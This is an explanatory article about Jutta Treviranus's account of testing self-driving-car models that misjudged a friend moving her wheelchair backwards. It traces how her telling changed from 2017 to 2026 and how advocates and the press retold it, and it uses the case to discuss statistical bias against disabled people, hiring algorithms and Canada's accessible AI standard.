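# Jutta Treviranus's example of the self-driving car and the wheelchair pushed backwards

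## The story and how Treviranus has told it

The backwards wheelchair is an anecdote from the study of disability and artificial intelligence (AI). In a test of software for self-driving vehicles, more data about wheelchair users reportedly increased the software's confidence in a dangerous mistake. Jutta Treviranus, who ran the test, is a professor of design at OCAD University in Toronto. In 1993 she founded the university's Inclusive Design Research Centre, which she still directs. Inclusive design means making products and services for the whole range of people instead of for a typical user. Treviranus also chaired the technical committee behind Canada's standard for accessible and equitable AI.

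In *We Count*, her talk to a 2020 workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium (the body that sets technical standards for the web), Treviranus said that in 2015 she tested machine-learning models that guide automated vehicles in intersections. She deliberately chose an unusual case, a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards across the road, "effectively but very erratically". Every model directed the vehicle to proceed, which on a real street would have meant running her friend over. The developers told her to come back when the models were more mature and had trained on more data about people in wheelchairs in intersections. When she returned, the newer models had trained on a great deal of such data, but they again directed the vehicle to proceed, this time "with greater confidence". She concluded that the data had made them confident that people in wheelchairs move forward. Treviranus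 described the episode as her "pivotal moment of alarm", and she uses it as the basis for a much wider argument about how statistical systems treat people far from the average.

The test put nobody in danger. The friend took part only through what Treviranus elsewhere calls a "capture", and the models were not yet driving cars on the street. When Treviranus says that the models "ran her over", she means that they returned a decision to proceed.

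### Detection, prediction and planning

A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples, called its training data. For a model that handles intersections, these might be many hours of recorded traffic, with cars, cyclists, pedestrians and a few people in wheelchairs. Nearly all of those wheelchair users will be facing the way they are going, so someone who travels backwards is an outlier, a case far from most others in the data. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. It reflects how strongly the training data favour that answer, so it can be high when the answer is wrong.

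Software for self-driving vehicles commonly splits the work into steps. Detection finds and classifies people and objects. Motion prediction forecasts where they will go next. Planning uses the forecast to decide whether the car should proceed, stop or turn. An error at any step can lead to the same collision, so a car can run over someone its software has correctly detected.

Treviranus attributes the fault to motion prediction. A model can apply a pattern about how wheelchairs move only to something it has already classed as a wheelchair. So on her account, the software identified the friend correctly but predicted her direction wrongly, and this led to the decision to proceed. In a retelling by DREDF, an American disability-rights organisation, the system instead failed to recognise the friend as a person at all, which would be a failure of detection.

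Treviranus's own writing does contain something similar to that version, though. On 30 October 2018 she published an account of the test on the blogging platform Medium, titled "Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better". (Sidewalk Toronto was a plan by a sister company of Google for a sensor-filled district on the city's waterfront.) Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) quote the main passage in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University. In that passage, Treviranus recalls hearing after the first test that the models were immature and "not yet smart enough to recognize people in wheelchairs". Taken literally, this means that the models failed to detect them. Her own explanation, that the models expected wheelchairs to go the other way, comes after the retest.

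Both diagnoses could be right. The early models may have missed the wheelchair or taken it for something else, while the later ones registered it but misjudged where it was going. In that case, the added data fixed one fault and exposed another, but the car's decision stayed the same. Nothing Treviranus has said rules this out. It would complicate the story slightly, because "greater confidence" would then be a comparison between two different mistakes.

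In 2018 she was also careful to present her explanation as a guess, writing "I can only presume" that the models had learned from the average behaviour of wheelchairs that they "go in the opposite direction". Her caution makes sense if the models returned only a decision and a confidence score, because a tester who sees "proceed" and a number cannot tell which step went wrong. By 2020 she was stating the explanation without that qualification, and she has done so since, although it is still her inference.

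Treviranus does not spell out why a model that predicts wheelchairs will move forwards would treat the road as clear, but her wording suggests a likely geometry, reconstructed here. Suppose the friend is crossing a street backwards from the south kerb to the north, so she faces the kerb she has just left. A model that has learned from forward travel will predict that she is about to return to that kerb and leave the road. For a car in a lane she has not yet reached, the way ahead then looks clear, so the car proceeds and she backs into its path.

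The phrase "opposite direction" in the 2018 post fits this reading, as does a comparison Treviranus made in June 2026 as the speaker at the Manitoba Accessibility Office's *MAAW 2026 Webinar* (2026). She said that people at intersections often grab her friend and push her back to the part of the kerb she has just come from. Treviranus likened the models to these passers-by, who also fail to understand where her friend is going.

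The reconstruction works only for lanes that the friend has yet to enter. Once she has crossed a car's lane, the same mistaken forecast would predict that she will roll back through it, and the car ought to wait. Motion prediction also normally uses an object's last few positions as well as its orientation, and a second or two of video would show the chair moving away from the south kerb. To predict that it would move back towards that kerb, a model would have to give the chair's orientation a lot of weight. Alternatively, the friend's erratic path may have made her track hard to read, or the capture may have been a still image. Whittaker and colleagues call the material "footage", which suggests video, but Treviranus's word "capture" could mean a photograph, a film or a recording from some other sensor.

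The model's confidence could rise without changing the car's decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car proceeds whenever its software puts the chance of a collision below 5 per cent. After the first round of training, the model gives a 4 per cent chance that a wheelchair user facing the near kerb will move into the lane. The developers then add thousands of recordings of wheelchair users, almost all of them rolling forwards, and the estimate falls to 1 per cent. The car proceeds both times. The second estimate may even be more accurate for wheelchair users in general, but it is still wrong about the friend.

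### The tellings from 2017 to 2026

Treviranus described the friend in print before she described the test. *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), a two-page article in the summer issue of the Canadian magazine *Transportation Talk*, describes a friend with cerebral palsy who propels himself backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, cranes his neck to see behind him and does not travel in a straight line. This is his most efficient way of getting about independently. Treviranus wrote that the danger at intersections came from well-meaning strangers who doubt that he is competent, sober or safe, so they take hold of the chair, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk. Cerebral palsy also affects his speech, so he has trouble explaining himself to them.

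The article discusses automated vehicles and people who do not move as software expects, but it makes only predictions and reports no test. Treviranus wrote that machines were unlikely to understand her friend any better than strangers do, "given the trajectory of machine learning", and warned that systems which ignored outliers like him would amplify the misunderstanding. Yet according to the dates she has given since, she had already watched a set of models fail on exactly this case two or even four years before the article.

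The gap has several possible explanations. A two-page article in a trade magazine has little room, and an agreement with the developers or with whoever arranged the test might have prevented her from mentioning it. The retest, which is the point of the story, may have happened after the article. Or the whole test may have taken place between the summer of 2017 and October 2018, and she later misremembered the year. The same article announced a "race to the edge", in which universities and colleges would set secret tests that October to see which machine-learning systems could cope with untypical scenarios, with public results, so she was arranging tests of this general kind at the time. But she has not connected the race with the wheelchair story, and both of her dates for the test fall before the race.

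The Medium post of October 2018 is the earliest known written account of the test. It already contains the main elements: the capture of the friend, the unanimous decision to run her over, the talk of immature models, the return visit and the "greater confidence". Whittaker and colleagues thank Treviranus for her edits and suggestions to their report, so she probably had a chance to correct the quoted passage.

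The friend is a woman in the 2018 post and in the slides of a talk that Treviranus gave in Sweden in June 2019, *Artificial intelligence that does not discriminate*, of Funktionsrätt Sverige, a Swedish federation of disability organisations. One slide gives her a different first name from the one in the 2017 article. The slides give no details of the test, but they introduce it as a "pivotal, galvanizing moment of alarm" and follow it with the remark that smarter is not always better, so the story was part of her talks by then.

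Treviranus may know two people who travel this way, but the descriptions are so alike that it seems at least as likely that she is describing one friend and changed some details for privacy. The 2017 article describes a friend who is fast and efficient, follows an erratic path and has to deal with strangers who push the chair back where it came from. The later accounts of the woman include all of these traits. Whether they are the same person hardly matters for the test, since the models had to judge a way of moving, but anyone tracing the events cannot simply treat the 2017 article as a description of the person in the capture.

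Treviranus has given different dates for the test. In 2020 she placed it in 2015, but in Manitoba in June 2026 she placed it around 2013, and she gave 2013 again two months later in the podcast episode This is HCD's *The Human Starburst* (2026). In the 2020 talk she gave 2015 as the year of the first test, so a first test in 2013 and a return in 2015 would not explain the difference. A speaker recalling something from a decade earlier can easily be two years out. The date matters because the software in this field was changing quickly, and a reader who does not know the year cannot tell what sort of model she is likely to have tested.

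Treviranus's account of how the test came about has also become more specific. In 2020 she said that she "had the opportunity" to test the models. In Manitoba she said that someone had asked her to, but not who. On the podcast she said that "our Ministry of Transportation" had asked her and her colleagues to try out systems that would decide whether a vehicle in an intersection should proceed, stop or turn. She works in Toronto, so she presumably meant Ontario's ministry. The three versions are compatible, and the last is the most useful because the ministry might have kept a record.

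Both 2026 accounts also add that the developers had oversampled the data on wheelchair users before the retest, giving this rare group more weight in the training data than its share of the population. On the podcast she limited this to "some cases", and in the 2020 talk she mentioned only a great deal of data. Oversampling strengthens the story considerably because it answers the obvious objection that the data still included too few wheelchair users for the models to learn from. If the developers did oversample, the remaining shortage was of people who travel backwards, and extra recordings of ordinary wheelchair users would not have supplied them. But she added this detail more than ten years after the events, by her own dating, so it deserves less weight than the parts that have been in the story since 2018.

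In Manitoba, Treviranus introduced the story as an old one that many of her listeners had probably heard. On the podcast, she complained that people have retold it often and "in sometimes not very accurate ways", though she did not say which versions she meant. She also said that automated vehicles have progressed since 2013 but that their developers still have not addressed the problem she found. She mentioned no later test to support this, so it is her opinion of the current technology, separate from her report of what the older models did.

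### What the accounts leave out

Across these accounts, Treviranus does not name the developers or say how many models she tested, what type they were, or whether they worked from camera images, other sensors or a simulated scene. She also does not say how many trials there were, how long passed between her two visits, how much data the developers added, or whether any of it showed a wheelchair moving backwards. She gives no confidence figures, so "greater confidence" could describe a rise from 60 to 95 per cent or from 98 to 99, which would have very different implications for a car's behaviour. It is also unclear whether the models were more confident that the object was a wheelchair, that the wheelchair would move a certain way, or that the car should proceed. Her explanation implies the second, though the score she saw may have measured the third.

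Treviranus does not report how the same models responded to a wheelchair user who crossed facing forwards, which would have been the most helpful comparison. If they stopped for that person, the backwards travel would be to blame. But if they drove on, the problem would be with wheelchairs in general, or perhaps with pedestrians, and the friend's unusual way of moving would explain much less.

Everything known about the test comes from Treviranus. No technical paper, ministry document or statement by a developer has surfaced to confirm it, and nobody outside her circle can repeat it without the models or the capture. This doesn't suggest that the test never happened. An informal trial of unfinished software often leaves nothing in print, and she told the story to make a point to general audiences, who would have had little use for sensor types and trial counts. Her account of the central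 sequence has stayed consistent from 2018 to 2026. The details that vary are the year, who asked for the test and how the developers weighted their data, all of which people commonly forget or recall over a decade. Still, the only evidence for the story is one credible witness's recollection. If the ministry did ask for the trial, its files are the most likely place to find the developers' names and the year.

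## Why Treviranus says more data cannot fix the problem

Treviranus uses the test to make a general argument about statistical methods, and readers can check most of its steps without knowing who built the models or when. She starts from the claim, made on the This is HCD podcast, that every generation of AI is "mechanized statistical reasoning", meaning that the software picks whatever answer past cases make most probable. That description fits machine learning, including the models she tested, but not older expert systems, which followed rules that people wrote by hand.

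Treviranus uses a picture she calls the human starburst to show where statistical reasoning fails. Since 1979 she has asked almost everyone she meets what they need to thrive, and she plots the answers on a multidimensional scatterplot, where people with similar needs are close together. She says that about 80 per cent of the needs cluster in the middle 20 per cent of the space. The needs of disabled people tend to be among the remaining 20 per cent, which are scattered across the rest of the space and grow further apart towards its jagged edge. An illustration in her *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024) lays a bullseye over the plot, with statistical conclusions marked "highly accurate" in the centre, "inaccurate" in the next ring and "wrong" at the edge.

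The percentages are rough, since Treviranus calls her data set informal and ad hoc and does not say how many people she has asked or how she turned their answers into positions on a plot. In an essay for the Inclusive Design Research Centre, she equates the starburst with both the bell curve and the 80/20 rule of the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found that a fifth of Italy's citizens owned four-fifths of its land. The bell curve and the 80/20 rule are different mathematical shapes. If needs followed a bell curve in each of many independent dimensions, hardly anyone would sit near the centre, because nearly everyone would be unusual in some respect. But her argument rests only on the weaker premise that some people differ greatly from most others in the respect that matters to a particular decision. The friend is an outlier for a self-driving car because of the way she moves, but she might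 be entirely typical for software that recommends music.

People trying to make data fairer usually assume that a disadvantaged group forms a cluster, with enough in common for a model to learn what is typical of its members. Treviranus thinks this assumption oversimplifies any group and fails completely for disability, because the only thing disabled people have in common in the data is their distance from the average. Even people with the same diagnosis differ widely. Someone blind from birth may need quite different things from someone who lost their sight as an adult. Stigma also leads people to hide a disability in some settings and not in others, which leaves gaps in the records that are hard to correct.

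Treviranus therefore argues that fair representation would not be enough. Even if a data set included every kind of disabled person in exact proportion to their numbers, each kind would still be rare, and they would differ too much to form one large group. In the 2024 article she writes that in this situation "the machine will still side with the statistically average". Guo and colleagues gave a similar but more cautious warning in 2019, quoted on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2026), that disabled people, even when the training data include them, "may be overlooked as outliers by current AI techniques".

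### What the retest adds

In her 2020 talk, Treviranus distinguished three sources of discrimination. The first is gaps in the data, which arise when people leave no digital traces or when analysts delete their records as noise. The second is bias that people introduce when they label or interpret data. The third, which she called "much more fundamental", is the way statistical methods themselves treat small minorities.

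Treviranus concluded from the retest that the problem was more fundamental than missing data. The developers had reasonably guessed that a gap in the data was the cause, since a model that has seen very few wheelchairs may fail with an unusual wheelchair user even if the method is sound. The retest ruled out that explanation, at least for wheelchairs in general.

In her 2017 article, Treviranus mainly blames the practice of "cleaning" data, in which analysts remove outliers to make the dominant pattern stand out. She expects systems to improve if they learn from edge cases, which is largely an argument for different data. Her claim that no amount of representation will be enough comes from her later work, in which the retest is the main example.

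### How confidence can rise in the wrong answer

A small calculation shows the mechanism. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and Treviranus does not use it herself. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a wheelchair user will move the way they are facing, and it does so by counting past cases:

(forward cases + 1) / (all cases + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the model from being certain on thin evidence. With no cases at all, the formula gives one half.

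| Wheelchair users in the data | Of these, moving backwards | Estimated chance of moving the way they face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 98 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 998 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 998 | 1 | 0.998 |

As the data grow, the estimate rises, which is right for a wheelchair user picked at random. But the correct figure for the friend is close to zero, so the estimate becomes less accurate for her.

The last row shows proportional representation. If one wheelchair user in 998 travels backwards, a perfectly representative sample of 998 users will contain about one such person, who lowers the estimate by a thousandth. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave the estimate at about 0.999.

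Oversampling can change this, but only if the extra weight goes to the rare behaviour. Counting every wheelchair user ten times has the same effect as collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions. Counting only the backward traveller 100 times lowers the estimate to about 0.91, which leaves a 9 per cent chance of backward movement. Under the invented 5 per cent rule, the car would then wait. Nothing in Treviranus's accounts indicates that the developers added backward travellers, so her retest is evidence against adding more of the same data, but not against adding backward travellers.

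Such a fix would have two drawbacks. The model would now predict that one wheelchair user in eleven travels backward, so the car would also hesitate for many people who were about to leave the road. And the fix would do nothing for the next person who moves in a way that nobody thought to record. The second drawback supports Treviranus more strongly, because the people at the edge of her starburst are unusual in different ways.

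The calculation also assumes that the model puts all wheelchair users into one pool. If it instead sorted them by how the chair had moved over the previous second, the friend would join a pool containing one earlier case, a person who kept going backwards. The formula would then put her chance of moving the way she faces at one third. With no earlier case in the pool, it would give one half, reflecting the lack of evidence either way. So whether statistical reasoning treats her as an average wheelchair user depends on which differences between people the model takes into account, and training on mostly forward-moving people does little to make a model use this one.

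### Hiring, admissions and rare harms

Treviranus says the same pattern occurs in all automated decisions, and hiring is the example she develops most. Hiring tools learn what a company's successful employees have had in common, then look for applicants who resemble them. Recruiters can add preferences such as "culture fit" or a favourite university. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's Optimizing Diversity with Disability (*ODD*) project began after her team noticed such tools filtering out highly qualified disabled candidates. She argues that this also hurts employers, because a company whose staff all resemble its past employees will adapt badly when conditions change. In *The tyranny of the average* (University Affairs), she extends the point to university admissions software that selects students who match earlier successes, and to exam-monitoring software that flags unusual behaviour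 as suspicious.

At the intersection, the car's software is wrong about where a person is going, and anyone watching can see the mistake. But a hiring tool that looks for people like past employees may do exactly what its buyer asked, so the fault lies partly in the goal. The tool also has less chance to learn from its mistakes, because a company never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

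Treviranus doubts that the usual checks for bias would catch these failures. Auditors generally compare how a system treats a defined group, such as women, with how it treats everyone else. In the example above, a model that always predicts forward movement is right about 997 of 998 wheelchair users. An auditor who compared them with other pedestrians might well find the model more accurate for wheelchair users, and the score of 99.9 per cent would hide the one person it would run over. Categories can also make things worse for people who don't fit them. Treviranus's 2019 slides for Funktionsrätt Sverige list this among the harms of existing approaches to equity, saying that if the accessible version of something does not fit you, "it becomes your fault".

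Treviranus argues that risk assessments fail disabled people for a similar reason. Disabled people differ so much that the harms they suffer also differ, and each may happen only once. An assessor who looks for a statistically significant pattern will find none and will dismiss the reports as anecdotes. She also criticizes laws that regulate only high-impact decisions, including the European Union's AI Act, though she considers it the most advanced regulation so far. Such laws miss what she calls "harm by a thousand cuts", in which many small automated decisions can all go against the same person.

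Treviranus's own story is the kind of anecdote she says assessors dismiss, and dismissing such anecdotes can be a mistake. A single failure is almost no evidence of how often a system fails, but it shows that the system can fail in that way. For a car approaching a person in the road, that may be reason enough to act.

### Her remedies and their results

The 2017 "race to the edge" was a proposal for better testing. Treviranus wrote that the most popular machine-learning developers had expressed interest in taking its secret tests of unusual cases. She gave no results from it in her 2020 talk or her 2026 podcast interview.

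In the 2020 talk she described an experiment in changing the training itself, which her team called the "lawnmower of justice". They tried to cut the top off the bell curve, so that a model gained no advantage from the number of similar people in the middle and had to take account of the edges. Applied to the calculation above, this might mean keeping only 20 of the 997 forward-moving people along with the one who moved backwards. The estimate would fall from 0.998 to about 0.91, much as it did with oversampling. The method would help a little even if the data contained no backward traveller, since 20 forward cases alone give about 0.95 where 998 gave 0.999. However, the model would lose most of its information about the majority. Treviranus called the lawnmower a very early model. She said that systems that value the edge adapt better to change and detect risk, but she gave no figures, and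 no other account of the experiment has surfaced.

For hiring, Treviranus proposes turning the search around, so that the software looks for skills a company lacks. She describes this as a move from exploiting data to exploring it. Independent evidence supports this approach. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives extra credit to the applicants the firm knows least about. MIT Sloan, where Li works, calls this credit an "exploration bonus", because the firm stands to learn the most by giving such people a chance. Using data from a Fortune 500 company, Li and colleagues found that the algorithm's candidates were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those chosen by the firm's existing practice. Conventional algorithms trained on past outcomes also improved hiring rates, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

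That study did not cover disability, and its findings may not extend to disabled applicants if Treviranus is right that disabled people form no cluster. An exploration bonus is useful when the firm can learn about similar applicants from hiring one unusual person. Without a cluster, the firm would learn less from each hire, though the bonus would still get the applicant an interview. The method also does not carry over to driving, because a car cannot drive towards someone to find out which way they will go.

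The ODD project set out to study the question for disability. Its team planned to create artificial résumés with disabled applicants' help and run them through LinkedIn's recruiting software. But Basman, a developer on the team, reported in *Ensuring Equitable Outcomes from Automated Hiring Processes* that eight months into a twelve-month planning grant, the project's largest partners had provided no technical details or access to their hiring systems. Basman warned that no audit would be possible if this continued.

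Treviranus also wants disabled people to take part in every stage of building AI, including the decision whether to use it at all. She considers personas (invented typical users) and empathy exercises poor substitutes because they leave out the variety that matters. Her own test shows the value of participation, as she knew to try a wheelchair moving backwards from knowing someone who used one that way. But by her account, the developers responded to the case by collecting more data about wheelchair users in general. Participants may change very little if they can point out a failure but have no say over the remedy.

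Her argument has had its clearest practical effect in the Canadian AI standard whose committee she chaired. Her centre prepared the draft, and the final version appeared in December 2025. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and the definition includes the point that proportional representation in the data cannot fix it. (Economists use the same term for judging individuals by the average of their group.) Organisations that follow the standard must obtain informed consent and offer an equivalent alternative before subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions. They must also keep a public registry of harms, including those from low-impact decisions, and they may not delay protection against serious harm just because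 nobody can quantify the risk.

The standard also requires organisations to prevent disabled people from being underrepresented in training data and to report separately how well a system performs for them. It therefore treats better data as necessary but insufficient, a more moderate position than the slogan that more data cannot help. Compliance is voluntary, though Treviranus said in August 2026 that she hoped the standard would become regulation.

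Its main safeguard, which lets a job applicant refuse automated screening and ask for a human decision, would be hard to apply at an intersection because the car must decide about whoever is in the road. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's register of AI risks has a more useful principle for that situation. It advises against relying on AI for people or situations that are out of distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. For a car, that could mean stopping whenever the software has no good basis for predicting what someone will do. But the software would first have to detect that it had no such basis, and the models in Treviranus's story reported greater confidence.

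## How others have cited the example

Treviranus's argument depends on the second half of her story, in which models with more training repeated the mistake. Much of the writing that cites the story leaves this half out. Some of it also describes the software's mistake differently. The version that DREDF took to the United States Congress did not name her.

### A friend but no test

*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, by Trewin, Basson and colleagues, describes the friend but does not mention a test. It appeared in the newsletter *AI Matters* in September 2019, and Treviranus is one of its nine authors. The article reports on a workshop in October 2018, where 40 disability advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners discussed whether AI would treat disabled people fairly. One unnamed participant described a friend who pushes a wheelchair backwards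 with their feet. The participant was very probably Treviranus, who published her account of the test on Medium the same month as the workshop.

Trewin and colleagues use the friend to illustrate that automated vehicles must reliably recognise people who use different kinds of wheelchair or move in unusual ways, which they call "a matter of life and death". Their version does not describe any software failing. They recommend including disabled people in the data that developers use to build models and in testing.

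The developers in Treviranus's story could say that they had followed the advice about data, since they added data about wheelchair users before the retest. But Trewin and colleagues also say that data about disabled people should not be "completely subsumed" by data about people whom developers presume to be normal, which is close to Treviranus's objection to proportional representation. They also point out that developers need data about disability but people may put themselves at risk by disclosing it, a conflict that the wheelchair story does not raise.

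The article treats the friend as a recognition problem. The workshop's other public safety examples mostly concern people whom a system detects but misreads. A dishevelled man who paces and mutters in an airport lounge may look like a threat when he is only afraid of flying. Deaf people who sign may look angry because of their strong facial expressions, and someone whose prosthesis alters their gait may seem to be hiding a weapon. Treviranus explains her test as an error of prediction, which would put the friend with these people.

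### The version in which the software sees no person

Several later versions of the story repeat a sentence that Moura (2022) wrote in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*. Moura was a doctoral student in social policy at Brandeis University and an intern at DREDF, which published the brief in November 2022. Moura tells the story in a discussion of pedestrian detection, which cites research showing that standard detection models are less precise for pedestrians with darker skin, then says that "anecdotal evidence" suggests a similar problem for disabled people.

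Moura retells Treviranus's anecdote but calls her only "a researcher" in the main text. In Moura's account, Treviranus tested a model with visual captures of a friend who propels herself backward using her feet and legs. The system "failed to recognize her as a person" and indicated that the vehicle should proceed, which would have caused a collision. Moura mentions one model, whereas Treviranus describes several that all made the same decision. Treviranus's 2017 article also mentions the feet.

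The larger difference is that Moura says the software failed to see a person. Treviranus does not say this in any of the tellings described earlier. Two of Moura's notes give the source of the story as Treviranus's Medium post of October 2018. Moura's wording may come from the remark in that post about models not yet recognising people in wheelchairs. The words "as a person" also fit Moura's wider argument in the brief that developers who treat disabled people as "edge cases" build into their software a view of them as less than fully human.

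The diagnosis would affect how a regulator tests cars. A regulator who accepted Moura's version might place a wheelchair user in front of a car and check that the software recognizes a person. A car could pass this test every time and still run over Treviranus's friend because of a prediction error.

Moura returns to the story in a later passage about data. When the researcher raised her concerns, the developers told her that the model would improve once it was trained on more images of people using wheelchairs. Moura takes this to suggest that the developers had not made it a priority to include disabled people in the original training data. That is a reasonable reading, though the developers may have wanted such images and had trouble getting them. The main text doesn't mention the retest, so readers don't learn from it whether the model improved.

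Moura does warn against relying on "more data" as the answer to bias, but for other reasons. Disabled people already face more surveillance than others. Records of a disability can expose someone to discrimination, and people may be identifiable even from supposedly anonymous data. Collecting the data would carry these risks even if it made the software work perfectly. The retest raises the separate worry that disabled people might accept those risks and still not get a safer car.

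Moura and Treviranus also differ about the cause. Moura blames these failures on specific decisions that people made in designing the software, and denies that they happen because some people are harder to identify or categorise. Treviranus thinks some people are harder for a statistical system to get right, even when its designers mean well. They disagree less if relying on a statistical method for such people counts as a design decision, but their views still lead to different priorities. Moura mostly wants developers to change how they work, by involving disabled people from the start, having outsiders audit their data and algorithms, and preferring software whose workings people can inspect. Treviranus would accept most of these changes but doubts that a conventional statistical system can serve people at the edge even if its developers make all of them.

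### From the brief to Congress and the press

DREDF's undated page *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Accessibility for People with Disabilities* has almost the same sentence as Moura's. It introduces the story with "for example", where Moura mentioned anecdotal evidence, and it changes "the system" to "the AV's system" (AV means autonomous vehicle). The second change is small but misleading, because it suggests that Treviranus tested a vehicle.

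DREDF used the same wording in testimony to a congressional hearing in March 2023, quoted in *Robotaxis Won't Get Us There* (Black and Zivarts, 2023). DREDF gave the story as an example of the risk that disabled people face when data sets leave them out. That risk may well be real, but the retest makes the story an awkward example of it.

Black and Zivarts, who work on transport for the advocacy group Disability Rights Washington, use the testimony to argue against relying on robotaxis. They place it near accounts of two real collisions. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. At the Tokyo Games in 2021, one of Toyota's automated shuttles hit a visually impaired Paralympic athlete. A reader could easily mistake the wheelchair story for a third collision, although the quoted testimony describes the researcher as testing a model.

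Their case does not depend on the story. They also object that robotaxis may be unaffordable, that neither Cruise nor its rival Waymo had put a wheelchair-accessible vehicle into service, and that easier driving would encourage sprawl, which is bad for people who cannot drive. They would prefer public money and effort to go into housing, land use and transit even if the cars became perfectly safe. The retest would have supported their case better than the part they quote, because it gives a reason to doubt the industry's assurance that such faults will disappear as the technology matures.

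Nonprofit Quarterly, an American magazine, quotes Moura's sentence but leaves out the warning that the evidence is anecdotal. The writer then claims, much more broadly, that a car's sensors will register people only if they move in an expected way, such as walking, and concludes that self-driving cars "do not always see disabled people as people". One informal test of unfinished software cannot support a conclusion about self-driving cars in general. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Treviranus's explanation of the retest, since models that registered only people on foot could hardly have learned how wheelchair users move.

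The brief, DREDF's page, the testimony and the magazine all tell the story in nearly the same sentence, and the only source Moura gives for it is Treviranus's post. Someone who came across all four might think that several people had found the same fault. The later versions make the shared source hard to find because they call Treviranus "a researcher", and a reader has to go back to Moura's notes for her name.

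The American Council of the Blind's *Draft Disability Access in AVs and Motor Vehicles Bill*, from 2025, lists CT Tyson of DREDF as a contact, apparently the C. Tyson who edited Moura's brief. The bill would require, within eight years, a federal safety rule to ensure that automated driving systems can "detect and respond to disabled pedestrians". Nothing shows that the wheelchair story prompted this provision, but the words "and respond to" would matter for someone like Treviranus's friend, because a rule about detection alone would not cover a car that detected her and kept driving.

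### Versions that keep the retest

The AI Now Institute's 2019 report quotes Treviranus at length, so it includes the return visit. Gerry Scullion, the regular host of This is HCD, also includes it in his August 2026 introduction to her interview. His account is slightly firmer than hers because he leaves out her remark that the developers oversampled the data only in some cases.

Scullion concludes from the story that more data "doesn't fix a biased AI" and can make it "more confidently wrong". A single test cannot establish the first claim, because it is a general rule. The second needs only one example, and the retest is one if Treviranus remembers it correctly and the added data caused the rise in confidence.

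*Disability as an AI Outlier*, an anonymous note on the study-notes website 1cademy, last updated in December 2023, retells the example much less carefully. The writer keeps the phrase "greater confidence" but does not name Treviranus, and says that the models "ran over" the friend without explaining that nobody was in danger. One garbled sentence has the researcher showing the footage to herself instead of to the models. The writer also says the friend "liked to roll backwards", which makes an efficient way of getting around sound like a whim.

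The writer presents Treviranus's explanation as fact, too, and makes it absolute by saying that the models assumed all wheelchair users would always move forward. But a model can assign a very high probability to forward movement and still allow a small chance of backward movement.

The same entry describes the models at the retest as "later, more sophisticated" ones, a detail that Scullion's summary omits. Treviranus has also said that the developers asked her to come back when their models were more mature. So the design of the models may have changed between her two visits as well as the data, and a better design could have made them more confident even without the extra wheelchair users. To separate the two causes, the developers would have had to train the same model with and without the added data and compare the results. Treviranus doesn't report that anyone did this.

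### Similar examples from other writers

Two other scholars have made points so similar to Treviranus's that a reader might take them for citations of her. In September 2022, Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist at the University of Bonn, spoke at a summit in Berlin on the inclusion of disabled people in the G7 countries. In the published text, *Disrupting the Injustice of AI* (van Wynsberghe, 2022), she says that autonomous vehicles which fail to recognise people in wheelchairs "may opt to run such a person over". She later says that adding more data to training sets is not enough, and calls for society to treat AI as a social experiment, with measurements and ethical guardrails.

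Van Wynsberghe does not name Treviranus or mention a friend, a test or anyone travelling backwards. She attributes the wider point, that AI systems are less likely to perceive people who do not fit the norm, to unnamed "studies". Her example could derive from the wheelchair story, but the worry is obvious and she may have reached it another way.

In the conference abstract *Outlier bias*, Shiloh Deitz of Rutgers University uses the title term for harm that comes from AI's inability to handle nuance, context and exceptions. Deitz lists wheelchair users among the people whom automated vehicles and delivery robots have failed to "see" or comprehend, along with people walking with service animals or bicycles. The idea closely resembles Treviranus's, but the abstract does not cite her or her story. Deitz based the argument on a separate study of how well models find curb ramps.

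### One story, two conclusions

Writers who stop at the first test, or who mention only the friend, use the example to call for more representative data and stricter standards. Those who include the retest use it to question whether representation is enough. Both readings have some support in the story, but people who know only the shorter version can't tell that Treviranus uses it to argue against the remedy they draw from it.

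The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because data can be representative in some ways and not in others. Moura asks for data sets that cover many types of disability and include people of different ethnic backgrounds, genders and ages. Developers could do all of this without recording anyone who travels backwards, and the friend is unusual to a car because of how she moves. Moura's recommendation that developers think carefully before removing outliers would help her more, since any recording of someone travelling backwards would at least stay in the data. But as in the earlier calculation, developers would also have to give that recording far more weight than its share of the data.

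## Whether more data would make the car stop

The developers who told Treviranus to come back after more training had a better case than her story suggests. A larger set of recordings contains more examples of rare behaviour as well as common behaviour. If one wheelchair user in 998 travels backwards, as in the earlier example, recordings of 998,000 users would include about 1,000 who do. That would not help a model that pools all wheelchair users, but a model that sorted them by their recent movement would have 1,000 cases like the friend's. If all of those people kept going backwards, the friend's chance of moving the way she faces would be about 0.1 per cent under the earlier formula.

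Hardly any developer could record a million wheelchair users. It would be far cheaper to film the few who travel backwards, or to add such people to a simulated street.

### Adding the missing cases

*WheelPose* (2024) gives an idea of how simulation might work. It generated artificial movements of wheelchair users to improve pose estimation, in which software works out the position of someone's body from an image. Thirteen people who use wheelchairs every day reviewed the movements and found them realistic. The researchers also asked them which common movements were missing, a question that could well bring up backward travel. A developer would still have to copy the behaviour closely, because a simulated chair that rolls smoothly in reverse would poorly represent someone who pushes with her feet and follows an erratic path.

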